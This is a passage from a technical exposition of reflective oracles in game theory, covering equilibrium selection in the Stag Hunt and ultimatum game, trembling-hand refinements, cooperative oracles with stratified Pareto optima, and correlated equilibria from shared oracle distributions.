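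The theorem requires the causal answer because mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of this game. Agents who cooperated would have to follow a different decision rule. If rational copies should cooperate, the proof still holds, but best-response agents are not a model of ideal rationality. The fact that they play a Nash equilibrium is then a weaker reason to think that rational players would.

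## Which equilibrium is played

When a game has several Nash equilibria, the agents' reflective oracle decides which one they play, and the payoffs can differ widely.

### A Stag Hunt with a valuable hare

In Goldberg's version of the Stag Hunt, a hare is worth an eighth of a share of the stag. Suppose instead that it is worth three quarters.

| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
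| **Hunter 1: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Let action 1 be the stag, divide the payoffs by 4, and let s be the other hunter's probability of hunting the stag. The stag then has expected utility s and the hare 3/4, so

P(E = 1) = (s − 3/4 + 1) / 2 = s/2 + 1/8.

This is above one half exactly when s is above 3/4. If either hunter goes after the stag with a higher probability than that, the oracle must always send the other after the stag, and then the first as well. If either probability is lower, both hunters must always hunt hares. That leaves three possibilities:

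| Probability that each hunts the stag | Probability that each comparison machine outputs 1 | Expected payoff to each hunter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/8 | 4 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 3 |

In the mixed equilibrium, the two players hunt the stag together 9/16 of the time. But 3/8 of the time one of them hunts it alone and gets nothing, so on average they do no better than if they had both hunted hares.

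In the Stag Hunt, as with the self-confirming machine, an oracle's answers can make themselves correct. An oracle that leads both hunters to hunt hares is right about both comparison machines, because each hunter does better with a hare when the other hunts one. Each hunter's payoff is still 1 lower than with an oracle that leads both to hunt the stag.

### Leaving the choice to the oracle

cousin_it, a reader of the November 2014 forum post, asked whether different solutions of the post's consistency condition amount to different methods of equilibrium selection, and whether bargaining problems such as the ultimatum game are then "outsourced" to the oracle. Benya_Fallenstein agreed that "the question of what equilibrium gets played gets outsourced to the oracle", but would not call an oracle a selection method. Many oracles match each equilibrium of a given game, because an oracle also answers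 questions about everything else. For example, two oracles can both lead the hunters to hunt the stag but give different answers about the self-confirming machine. And if two selection methods pick the same equilibrium of a game, the oracle's answers about that game do not reveal which method was used.

An oracle also differs from a selection method in what it takes as input. A selection method takes a game and returns an equilibrium, whereas an oracle answers queries about particular programs, and one can write the same game as many different programs. Suppose we write two versions of the Stag Hunt that differ only by an idle line of code. We can fix the answers at "stag" for the first version and "hare" for the second, and the existence theorem guarantees a reflective oracle that gives these answers. The hunters' behaviour under that oracle depends on the idle line. An oracle may follow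 a sensible rule across all games, but it doesn't have to.

This freedom matters a great deal in bargaining. Suppose two players each demand a share of $10, and get what they demanded if the demands add up to at most $10 and nothing otherwise. Every pair of positive demands that adds up to exactly $10 is an equilibrium, so the players can split the money evenly under one reflective oracle, while one of them gets $9.99 under another.

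### Payoff dominance, risk dominance and focal points

Game theorists have looked for principles to settle such cases. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Selten set out to give every game a single solution. Two of their criteria conflict in the Stag Hunt.

Payoff dominance favours an equilibrium that gives every player more than the alternative does. Each hunter gets 4 from the stag and 3 from hares, so it favours the stag.

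The risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer one for players who don't know which equilibrium the others have in mind. In games with two players and two actions, it is the equilibrium with the larger product of what each player would lose by deviating alone. A hunter who abandons a joint stag hunt loses 1, so the product for the stag is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who goes after the stag while the other hunts hares loses 3, so the product for hares is 3 × 3 = 9, and hares are risk dominant. In Goldberg's version, with payoffs of 8 and 1, the products are 49 for the stag and 1 for hares, so the stag is selected by both criteria.

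*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) explains the reasoning behind risk dominance as follows. Each hunter initially assigns probability z to the other hunting the stag, and hunts it too if z is above 3/4. Neither hunter knows the other's z. If each treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, each expects the other to hunt the stag with probability 1/4. The expected payoff is then 1 for hunting the stag and 3 for hunting hares, so both hunt hares.

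Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when the two conflict. Robert Aumann argued that talking beforehand need not help the hunters coordinate on the stag. In his kind of example, hares are scarcer when both hunt them, so a hare hunter gains by persuading the other to chase the stag. Each hunter would then promise to hunt the stag whatever they really planned, and the promise would carry no information. (In the game above a hare is always worth 3, so a hare hunter has no reason to make that promise falsely.) Harsanyi and Selten accepted the point, and concluded that anyone who thinks payoff dominance essential has to build it into the concept of rationality from the start. Harsanyi later changed his mind about giving payoff dominance priority. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) estimates how probable each equilibrium is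 from the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy. According to van Damme, the theory does not compare payoffs between equilibria.

Thomas Schelling's theory of focal points instead explains the choice by salience. People often coordinate on an option because it stands out to all of them, perhaps through its name or a shared custom, even if the payoffs do not single it out. Many theorists think the stag is focal because it is best for everyone. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, give the argument that the hunters know they would talk each other into the stag if they could speak, so they can reach the same conclusion in silence. They object that this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group. They also ask whether you would accept a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000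 if the stranger declines. The equilibrium in which you both accept is better for both of you, but accepting is only worthwhile if you are at least 90% sure that the stranger will accept. In the experiments that van Damme and Carlsson cite, people often failed to coordinate on the equilibrium that was best for all.

### Does reflectivity favour the stag or the hare?

Nothing in the definition of a reflective oracle does, since all three equilibria meet its two conditions.

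Payoff dominance depends on information that these conditions don't use. Suppose each hunter gets an extra 2 whenever the other hunts hares. Two hare hunters now get 5 each, more than the 4 from the stag, so hunting hares becomes the payoff-dominant equilibrium. But the bonus doesn't depend on the hunter's own action, so it cancels out when the comparison machine subtracts one utility from the other. After rescaling, the machine still outputs 1 more than half the time exactly when s is above 3/4, and a reflective oracle has the same three options as before. Favouring the better equilibrium would require an extra condition on how good outcomes are for all the players, as in some proposals for cooperative oracles.

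Risk dominance survives this change, since a player's loss from deviating is also a difference between that player's own two payoffs. In a symmetric game like this one, an agent could find the risk-dominant action by querying the oracle about a comparison machine in which a fair coin replaces the other hunter. That machine outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so a reflective oracle must answer "hare". But an agent that always made this query would not respond to what the other player does. In Matching Pennies, both players' queries would be ties, so the oracle's answers could make both show heads every time, which is not an equilibrium.

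Salience could affect which equilibrium is played, because a query contains the full text of a program, including any names in it. An oracle could therefore lead the hunters to choose whichever animal the programmer listed first, but an oracle that led them to choose the other animal would be just as reflective.

Any selection rule may also fit poorly with the idea that players are ordinary parts of the world. A rule is consistent if, when we commit some players to their part of a solution, the rest of it is a solution of the game that remains. According to Van Damme, Norde and others proved in 1996 that the rule that accepts every Nash equilibrium is the only consistent one that always gives an answer and accepts exactly the best actions when there is a single player.

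For any chosen equilibrium, the proof constructs a larger game whose only equilibrium contains it. To single out the equilibrium in which both hunters hunt hares, we can add a landowner who may fence off the forest, which makes the stag worthless. The landowner gets 1/2 for leaving the forest open. For fencing it, he gets 1 if both hunters chase the stag and 0 otherwise. A hunter will chase the stag only if the other does so at least 3/4 of the time, so in any equilibrium where one of them sometimes chases it, both do so at least 3/4 of the time. They then chase it together at least 9/16 of the time, so the landowner does better by fencing off the forest. But then the hunters do better by hunting hares, so no such equilibrium exists. In the only equilibrium, both hunters hunt hares and the landowner leaves the forest open.

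If a gate that is always open replaces the landowner, the hunters face the original Stag Hunt. A rule that picks only the stag there must therefore make their behavior depend on whether a gate or a landowner left the forest open. A landowner would have reacted to a stag hunt and a gate would not, which a supporter of the rule could cite to justify the difference. That distinction is irrelevant to a best-response agent, because it holds everyone else's strategy fixed when it compares its own actions.

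### Adding noise to the oracle's answers

A weaker kind of selection keeps both the stag and the hare equilibria and removes only equilibria that depend on a player never making a mistake. It originates in trembling-hand perfection, which Selten (1975) introduced in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*. Suppose each player has a small chance of taking any action by accident. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, however small we make the probabilities of these mistakes, each player's strategy is still a best response to some such mistakes by the others.

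Oracles allow a very similar definition. Whenever a program calls the oracle, it receives a fair coin flip with a small probability ε, and the oracle's real answer otherwise. For each ε, there is an oracle that is reflective about programs with this noise. If these oracles' answers converge as ε shrinks to zero, the limit is a trembling-hand reflective oracle. It is also reflective in the ordinary sense, but some reflective oracles are not limits of this kind.

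The ultimatum game that cousin_it mentioned shows the difference. A proposer divides $10 by offering the responder either $1 or $5. The responder always accepts $5, and decides in advance whether to accept $1. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

| | Responder accepts $1 | Responder refuses $1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer offers $1** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Proposer offers $5** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

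Refusing is weakly dominated, meaning it is never better than accepting and sometimes worse, but it can still be part of an equilibrium. If the responder would refuse $1, the proposer does best to offer $5, so the responder never has to refuse and loses nothing by being willing to.

Let action 1 be the $1 offer for the proposer and accepting it for the responder. Let l be the probability of a $1 offer and r the probability that the responder accepts one. After we divide the payoffs by 10, the comparison machines give

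P(E_proposer = 1) = (0.9r − 0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.25 + 0.45r

P(E_responder = 1) = (0.1l + 1) / 2 = 0.5 + 0.05l.

Without noise, an oracle can set l and r to 0. The responder's query is then an exact tie, so the oracle may answer "refuse". These values also put the proposer's machine at 0.25, so the proposer must offer $5.

With ε = 0.02, the proposer offers $1 at least 1% of the time by accident. That raises the responder's machine to at least 0.5005, so the oracle must answer "accept". The responder then accepts 99% of the time, which raises the proposer's machine to about 0.70, so the oracle must answer "offer $1". The same happens for every smaller ε. A trembling-hand reflective oracle therefore selects the equilibrium in which $1 is offered and accepted, and rules out the even split.

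In the Stag Hunt, the noise removes nothing:

| Equilibrium | Probability that each hunts the stag when ε = 0.02 | What the oracle must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt the stag | 0.99 | "Stag", since 0.99 is above 3/4 |
| Both hunt hares | 0.01 | "Hare", since 0.01 is below 3/4 |
| Each hunts the stag with probability 3/4 | 0.75 | "Stag" about 75.5% of the time, which the noise lowers to 75% |

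As ε shrinks, all three approach the original equilibria. This follows from van Damme's more general statement that an equilibrium of a two-player game is trembling-hand perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. Neither strategy is dominated here, because chasing the stag is better if the other hunter does too, and chasing the hare is better if not. Van Damme and Carlsson add that the two pure equilibria are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone is worse off, and that strict equilibria satisfy even the most demanding refinements.

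### Changes to the game that do select

The oracle's freedom in the Stag Hunt also depends on both hunters knowing exactly what a hare is worth. Van Damme and Carlsson let this value vary and give each hunter a slightly inaccurate estimate of it. In the units used here, the value might be anywhere from −1 to 5, with every value equally likely.

A hunter who estimates that hares are worth more than 4 hunts them whatever the other does. One whose estimate is just below 4 has to allow for a chance of about one half that the other has a higher estimate and is hunting hares. The stag is then worth at most about 2 on average, so this hunter goes for hares too. Repeating this argument for lower and lower estimates shows that the hunters choose hares whenever their estimates are above 2. A similar argument, starting from negative values, where the stag is always better, shows that they choose the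 stag whenever their estimates are below 2. In both cases they make the risk-dominant choice. If the hunt needs three people instead of two, they switch at 4/3.

This argument still holds when the agents use a reflective oracle. We can round the estimates to small steps and treat each hunter at each possible estimate as a separate player. The agents then play an equilibrium of this larger game, and in every equilibrium a hunter who sees a value of 3 hunts hares. This is true whichever reflective oracle they use, even though an oracle could have led both hunters to hunt the stag if both had known that the value was 3.

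However, the result depends on the kind of uncertainty. Suppose instead that each hunter separately has a small chance of running into a hare too good to pass up. Hunting stag remains an equilibrium as long as that chance is at most 1/4, because each hunter still expects the other to hunt stag at least 3/4 of the time. Van Damme and Carlsson think that which of these models is right depends on the situation.

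Attitudes to risk can also matter when players learn from experience. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) studies this in large populations. In the long run, sufficiently risk-seeking populations settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and sufficiently risk-averse ones on the equilibrium with the better worst case, which in the Stag Hunt is the one where both hunt hares. For agents with an oracle, risk attitudes only move the threshold for chasing the stag, and both pure equilibria survive. Suppose the payoffs are amounts of food and a risk-seeking hunter's utility doubles with each extra unit. The stag is then worth 16, the hare 8 and an empty bag 1, so the hunter chases the stag only if the other does so with probability at least 7/15, instead of 3/4. For a risk-averse hunter who gains half as much utility from each extra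 unit as from the last, the threshold is 14/15.

In *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, Kuhle (2026) obtains the stag equilibrium by giving the hunters more to observe. Each hunter prepares for one animal, sees a noisy sign of what the other has prepared for, and can call off the hunt and start again after a delay. In every round, each also has a small chance of preparing for the stag by mistake. If the signs are accurate enough and the loss from delay is small enough, every equilibrium ends in a joint stag hunt with probability close to 1, even when hunting hares is risk dominant.

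The reason is that a hunter can prepare for the stag every time and call off the hunt until the other appears to have done the same. Suppose the signs are perfect, the other hunter prepares for the stag by mistake in 1% of rounds, and each delay reduces the payoff by 0.1%. Waiting for a mistake is then worth

0.01 × 4 / (1 − 0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 3.64,

which is more than the 3 from hunting hares. But if mistakes happened in fewer than about three rounds in a thousand, waiting would be worth less than 3, and hares would remain an equilibrium. Kuhle's result therefore needs mistakes that are frequent compared with the cost of delay, whereas trembling-hand perfection lets mistakes become as rare as we like. It also needs each hunter to have a veto. If either can force the hunt to go ahead at no cost, all three equilibria return.

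Best-response agents in the ordinary Stag Hunt have no such veto. An agent can ask the oracle how likely the other is to hunt the stag, but it cannot postpone its own hunt until it gets a better answer. The oracle's answers coordinate the hunters only if both consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify.

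## Selecting Pareto-optimal outcomes with cooperative oracles

Under a reflective oracle, both players of the Stag Hunt may hunt hares, although both would do better hunting the stag. In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) proposed using only reflective oracles whose outcomes are Pareto optimal for the programs involved. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other possible outcome is better for at least one program and worse for none. Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon developed the idea with Garrabrant.

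Each program comes with a utility function, perhaps as a comment in its code. The new condition only narrows the set of reflective oracles, so every program still does what its code specifies, and the oracle still has to answer every query correctly.

### The best of the existing equilibria

Best-response agents play a Nash equilibrium under every reflective oracle, so a cooperative oracle can at best select a good equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, it selects the one in which all players hunt the stag.

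An oracle that does this always exists, because every equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. Its answers about programs that do not depend on the hunters can stay the same.

In Bach or Stravinsky, the condition removes the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player an expected payoff of 2/3. It leaves both concerts as possible outcomes, because each player prefers a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it changes nothing for best-response agents, because their only equilibrium is mutual defection.

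### Agents that match each other's cooperation

Garrabrant's example for the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore uses different agents. Each cooperates with exactly the probability that the other cooperates.

An agent can do this without knowing that probability exactly. It runs the binary search described earlier, which gives the binary digits of the other's probability one at a time, and flips a fair coin (1 or 0) for each digit. It stops at the first digit that differs from the coin flip and cooperates if that digit is 1. The k-th digit decides the action with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the chance of cooperating is the sum of 1/2ᵏ over the digits that are 1, which equals the other's probability. The search takes two queries on average.

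Let p and q be the two players' probabilities of cooperating. In Tennenholtz's version of the game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so player 1 gets 1 + 2q − p. If both players are matching agents, the only requirement is that p = q, so any common value from 0 to 1 is consistent and gives each player 1 + p. A reflective oracle may therefore make both players defect, but a cooperative oracle must make both cooperate.

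Mutual cooperation is still not a Nash equilibrium, but matching agents don't hold each other's strategies fixed, so the theorem about best responses doesn't apply to them. Their results depend on whom they meet:

| Opponent of a matching agent | Matching agent's probability of cooperating | Payoffs (matching agent first) |
|---|---|---|
| Another matching agent, with a cooperative oracle | 1 | 2, 2 |
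| Always defects | 0 | 1, 1 |
| Best-response agent | 0 | 1, 1 |
| Always cooperates | 1 | 2, 2 |
| Cooperates with probability 0.01 less than the matching agent, or never if that is negative | 0 | 1, 1 |

The matching agent could have received 3 by defecting against an opponent that always cooperates. In the last row, a difference of 0.01 eliminates all cooperation because each player has to stay at or below the other until both reach zero. An agent that tolerated the difference would give its opponents a reason to undercut it.

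Jessica Taylor suggested an agent that does not need a special oracle. It cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise matches the opponent. If two copies cooperate with probabilities p and q, then p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the only solution is p = q = 1. However, the agent also cooperates with probability ε against an unconditional defector. According to a comment under *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (2017), cooperative oracles grew out of a search for an agent that cooperates with itself under every reflective oracle and is never exploited, even by ε.

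Oesterheld's robust program does the same thing as Taylor's agent, but without an oracle. It cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends when one of them cooperates outright, on average after 1/ε runs. With three players, each program simulates two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and for small ε the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) avoid this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by having each program first draw a random depth and then feed its simulations random numbers that make them stop earlier. If the programs share a source of randomness, they can reach any achievable payoffs that give every player more than their threat point. Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared source, simulation cannot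 reach all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem.

### The jailer

Requiring the oracle that all programs share to be Pareto optimal for all of them does not rule out any reflective oracle. For every program there is another with the opposite utility function, so any change to the oracle that helps one hurts the other.

One such program is enough to stop Pareto optimality from singling out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Diffractor, a forum writer who wrote up and extended the proposal in 2018, adds a jailer who has no actions and wants the prisoners to do badly. Suppose the jailer's utility is minus the sum of theirs. If each prisoner cooperates with probability p, each gets 1 + p and the jailer gets −2 − 2p. Raising p makes the jailer worse off and lowering it makes the prisoners worse off, so every p is Pareto optimal for the three of them.

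The solution in *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* (2017) is to disregard players who only watch. In the version for oracles, one player depends on another if its strategy or its utility function may query the oracle about the other, directly or through a chain of further players. Everyone also depends on themselves. Replacing one reflective oracle with another is a stratified Pareto improvement for a given player if

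1. the player is better off,
2. nobody on whom the player depends is worse off, and
3. nothing changes for anyone who does not depend on the player.

An oracle is stratified Pareto optimal if no player has such an improvement. We can check the conditions for prisoner 1 when the prisoners move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The last row adds a hunter in an unrelated game.

| | Payoff before and after | Does prisoner 1 depend on them? | Do they depend on prisoner 1? | Requirement |
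|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner 1 | 1, 2 | Yes | Yes | Better off |
| Prisoner 2 | 1, 2 | Yes | Yes | Not worse off |
| Jailer | −2, −4 | No | Yes | None |
| Hunter | 4, 4 | No | No | No change |

The change meets every requirement, so mutual defection is not stratified Pareto optimal. The jailer would be better off if the change were reversed, but cannot reverse it because that would hurt the prisoners, on whom the jailer depends.

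Diffractor's formulas use the ordering sign for dependence in opposite directions. Read literally, they would rule out any improvement for prisoner 1 that hurts the jailer, which restores the original problem. The accompanying explanation agrees with the 2017 definition and the conditions above.

Neither stratified nor ordinary Pareto improvement is stricter than the other. Mutual cooperation is a stratified improvement but not an ordinary one, because the jailer loses 2 and the stratified definition places no requirement on players like the jailer. Conversely, an oracle that improved the Prisoner's Dilemma and an unrelated Stag Hunt at once would be an ordinary improvement but not a stratified one, although one could improve each game separately. A commenter objected that the stratified definition is stricter, because it requires some players' payoffs to stay the same where the ordinary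 definition only requires that they not fall. This would be right if the stratified conditions covered every player.

A reader of the 2017 post raised a more damaging criticism. Suppose the jailer can give a bonus of 10⁻¹⁰ to whichever prisoner the jailer chooses. The prisoners' utilities then depend on the jailer, so the jailer's preferences count in full and every p is optimal again, although intuitively the prisoners should still ignore the jailer. The reply conceded the point and said the group had not found a better notion of dependence. Garrabrant had already called the existing notion clunky, as it is based only on which queries a program may make, not on how much the answers matter.

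### Infinite chains of players

With finitely many players, a stratified Pareto optimum always exists. To construct one, we start with a group of players who depend only on each other, fix an outcome that is Pareto optimal for them, and then move on to players who depend on that group. In the example, the prisoners come first, and nothing is left to decide when the jailer's turn comes.

This procedure needs a first group to start from, which an infinite chain may not have. Suppose there is a player for every integer, and player i outputs 1 with probability rᵢ, which is also player i's utility. If the previous player's probability is positive, player i must use half of it. If it is zero, player i may use any probability. Then either all the probabilities are zero, or some player is the first with a positive one and the values halve from there on. Either outcome can be improved by choosing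 any player before the first positive one (or any player at all, if there is none) and raising that player's probability to 1. Players earlier in the chain stay at zero, and later players don't count in the comparison because the chosen player doesn't depend on them.

The 2017 post therefore uses a weaker notion, almost stratified Pareto optima. An outcome qualifies if, for each player, it is a limit of outcomes that are stratified Pareto optimal for that player. In the chain, the only such outcome is the one where every probability is zero. It is the limit as the first player with a positive probability moves further and further back, and it gives everyone the lowest possible utility. The post justifies the weaker notion by arguing that players with an oracle respond to each other almost continuously, so an improvement should count only if it remains an improvement under small changes in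 the outcome.

### What the theorems guarantee

Diffractor states that some reflective oracle is almost stratified Pareto optimal for all players. This oracle is fully stratified Pareto optimal for every finite group of mutually dependent players that depends, directly or indirectly, only on other finite groups, provided that every chain of dependence ends. Games with finitely many players meet this condition, so the "almost" matters only for cases like the infinite chain.

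A second result concerns games with finitely many players, each with finitely many outputs. Suppose the players query the oracle only about each other, always halt, and have strategies that vary continuously with the others' output probabilities. Then every outcome in which each player's strategy is a response to the others' actual probabilities occurs under some reflective oracle, and every outcome that is Pareto-optimal among these occurs under some cooperative oracle.

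Diffractor published only a proof sketch for the existence theorem and omitted the other proofs because they were long. Garrabrant stopped posting the series because a coauthor was preparing a formal paper. When a reader later asked about that paper, Garrabrant pointed to Diffractor's post.

Best-response agents don't meet the requirement of continuous strategies, because a tiny change in the opponent's action probabilities can make them switch actions. For these agents, we can use the theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues instead.

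Diffractor tried to drop the requirement but found an obstacle. Fixed-point theorems like Kakutani's allow a player a set of responses, provided the set contains every mixture of any two of its members. With oracles, such a set would naturally come from the different ways of answering ties. But suppose a player asks the oracle twice about a tied query, takes action 1 if both answers are 1, action 2 if only the first is, and action 3 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the actions have probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x. At x = 1 these are 1, 0 and 0, and at x = 1/2 they are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Their average is 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25, which no value of x produces.

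### Armstrong's locally Pareto agents

Stuart Armstrong tried to reach Pareto-optimal outcomes by changing the agents rather than the oracle. His "locally Pareto" agent uses the oracle to estimate both players' strategies very precisely. If small changes to both strategies would benefit both players, the agent shifts its own strategy slightly in that direction. Otherwise, it plays its estimated strategy. An outcome that still allowed such an improvement would contradict the oracle's answers, so every reflective oracle leads to a nearly Pareto-optimal outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, at least one player therefore almost always cooperates. Against an unconditional defector, that player is Armstrong's agent, which gets about 0 while the defector gets 3.

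Armstrong's fix is for an agent to defect whenever its expected payoff is clearly below 1, the amount it can guarantee itself. Two agents with this fix still reach a nearly optimal outcome, and each now gets at least about 1. An agent can also insist on more than 1, but if two agents' demands are incompatible, both defect. Another limit is that the outcome is only locally optimal. In the Stag Hunt, no small shift away from hunting hares helps both hunters, so the agents can keep hunting hares. A cooperative oracle compares whole outcomes, so two best-response agents using one would not both hunt hares.

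### Splitting the gains

The hardest cases have several Pareto optima, and the players disagree about which is best. The 2017 series formalises an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. Whatever the others do, the player must have some response that keeps the outcome in this set, and the responses must vary smoothly enough for Kakutani's theorem to apply. Some outcomes are therefore fair to everyone, and the procedure picks a Pareto optimum among them.

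For instance, suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks it fair to cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give the player 2.1 and the other 1.8. Each player will also accept less than 2.1, but only if the other's payoff falls below 1.8 by 0.1 for every unit the player gives up. The best outcome that both accept gives each about 1.77. This is slightly less than the 2 they would each get from full cooperation, but far more than they would get if they refused to compromise and defected.

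Diffractor applies the same idea to dividing $10. A responder who considers an even split fair can reject an offer of x dollars, for x below 5, with probability (5 − x)/(10 − x). The proposer's expected payoff is then (10 − x) × 5/(10 − x) = $5 for any such offer, so the proposer gains nothing by being greedy. If the proposer sincerely believes a 60/40 split is fair and offers $4, the responder rejects it one time in six, and the average payoffs are $5 for the proposer and $3.33 for the responder.

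These strategies enforce an idea of fairness that the player already has. Garrabrant says the question of how to define what is fair to a player is wide open, and Diffractor knows of no algorithm that would naturally arrive at a standard answer such as the Nash bargaining solution. The procedure also doesn't always select a single outcome. For example, if one prisoner always cooperates and the other objects only to cooperating more than their partner, any probability of cooperation by the second prisoner is fair and Pareto optimal.

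There is also no general decision rule to replace the best response. Diffractor builds a separate strategy for each game. In his version of Chicken, swerving pays 2, and driving straight pays 3 if the other driver swerves and 0 if not. Two drivers who both swerve with probability s get 5s − 3s² each, which is highest at s = 5/6. His agent therefore matches the opponent's probability of swerving up to 5/6, and drives straight if the opponent swerves more often than that. With a cooperative oracle, two such agents get 25/12 each, slightly more than the 2 they would get in the mixed equilibrium. But the 5/6 in the agent's code had to be calculated for this particular game, whereas a best-response agent can use the same one-line query in every game.

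Safe Pareto improvements are a later attempt to do without a shared idea of fairness. A change to how agents bargain is *safe* if it makes all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes the rough idea as making conflict less harmful while committing to bargain as if it were still as harmful as before.

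## Other kinds of oracle, and the equilibria they produce

Best-response agents play a Nash equilibrium under any reflective oracle, including a cooperative one, because separate oracle calls are independent and each comparison machine holds the other agents' strategies fixed. Changing either property can lead to a different kind of equilibrium.

### One oracle for everyone

At a workshop in May 2015, Jessica Taylor and five others replaced the separate coin flips with a single random draw of an oracle from a probability distribution, according to the *MIRIx Stanford report*. All programs consult the drawn oracle, which gives a definite answer to every query, so programs that make the same query get the same answer. The conditions for reflectivity stay the same, except that a machine's probability of outputting 1 is now an average over the draw.

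Best-response agents with such an oracle play what the workshop called a joint Nash equilibrium. This is a distribution over combinations of actions in which every action a player sometimes takes is optimal against the joint distribution of the other players' actions. That distribution includes correlations among the other players, but not correlations between their actions and the player's own.

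Chicken, with the same payoffs as before, shows the effect.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

Let action 1 be swerving, divide the payoffs by 3, and let s be the other driver's probability of swerving. The comparison machine then outputs 1 with probability

P(E = 1) = (2/3 − s + 1) / 2 = 5/6 − s/2,

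which is one half when s is 2/3. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each swerves with probability 2/3, they crash a ninth of the time, and each gets 2 on average.

With a shared oracle, the comparison machines constrain only how often each driver swerves. If each driver swerves 2/3 of the time, both machines output 1 with probability 1/2, regardless of how the drivers' actions are correlated. Let d be the probability of a crash. Each driver then goes straight alone with probability 1/3 − d, both swerve with probability 1/3 + d, and each gets 7/3 − 3d on average. Any d from 0 to 1/3 gives a joint Nash equilibrium. At d = 1/3, the drivers always do the same thing and average only 4/3, although either could guarantee 2 by swerving.

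A third player would notice this correlation. Suppose a spectator can either take a guaranteed 0.8 or bet that the drivers choose the same action, which pays 1 if they do. Independent drivers choose the same action 5/9 of the time, so the bet is worth about 0.56 and the spectator declines it. At d = 1/3 the bet always wins, so the spectator takes it. The spectator's comparison machine simulates both drivers with the same oracle, whereas each driver's machine replaces that driver's own action, which removes the correlation.

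### Judging an answer by what it reveals

At d = 1/3, a driver who gets the answer "straight" could infer that the other driver got it too, and would then prefer to swerve. The workshop ended before its participants had found questions that use this information. A later construction uses it by requiring each answer to be correct given that the oracle gave that answer.

Given a finite set of machines that always halt, an oracle O now assigns each machine M an answer O(M) from a list of options. M's query is for the option with the highest expected score, where M's score for an option may depend on the oracle's answers to other machines. A probability distribution D over oracles is a *reflective oracle distribution* if, for every machine M and every answer a that M gets with positive probability, a has the highest expected score of all the options under D conditioned on O(M) = a.

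In a game, player i's machine scores each action by the payoff player i would get if the other players took the actions the oracle names for them. Reflectivity then means that a player who is told to take action a, and updates on that fact, has no better alternative. This is the definition of a correlated equilibrium, with the oracle replacing the usual mediator, who draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player their part.

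M's scores must not depend on O(M). Without this restriction, the liar machine would be a problem again, and random answers could not solve it. Conditional on either answer, the liar outputs the opposite with certainty, so both answers would be wrong.

In Chicken, suppose the oracle gives probability 1/3 to each outcome other than the crash, which is the case d = 0:

| Answer | Probability that the other driver swerves | Payoff from swerving | Payoff from going straight |
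|---|---|---|---|
| "Swerve" | 1/2 | 2 | 3/2 |
| "Straight" | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each driver does best by following the answer, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Each gets (2 + 2 + 3)/3 = 7/3 on average, compared with 2 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The same calculation for other values of d shows that the drivers follow their answers only if d is at most 1/9. Correlated equilibrium therefore excludes the joint Nash equilibria with more crashes than independent drivers would have.

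This distribution is also not a mixture of Nash equilibria. A mixture that gives the mixed equilibrium any weight sometimes leads to a crash, and one that gives it no weight never has both drivers swerve. (The drivers could do even better by tossing a coin to decide which of them swerves, which is a mixture of the two pure equilibria and pays 2.5 each.)

### Existence and convexity

To prove that a reflective oracle distribution exists, we look for one in which the answers to different machines are independent, so that each machine has its own probabilities over answers. As in Nash's proof, Kakutani's theorem guarantees that we can choose these probabilities so that only the highest-scoring answers have positive probability, with expected scores calculated from those same probabilities. Learning the answer to a machine doesn't change the machine's expected scores, because the answers are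 independent and its scores don't depend on its own answer. The highest-scoring answers therefore stay the same after conditioning. For games, this argument produces a Nash equilibrium, which is a special case of a correlated equilibrium.

Reflective oracle distributions also form a convex set, meaning that every mixture of two such distributions, D₀ and D₁, is reflective. Suppose we use D₀ with probability 1 − θ and D₁ with probability θ, and machine M gets answer a. If only one distribution ever gives that answer, it must have come from that distribution, where it is correct. If both give it, each answer's expected score is a weighted average of its expected scores under D₀ and D₁. Since a scores at least as high as any alternative under both, it also does so on average.

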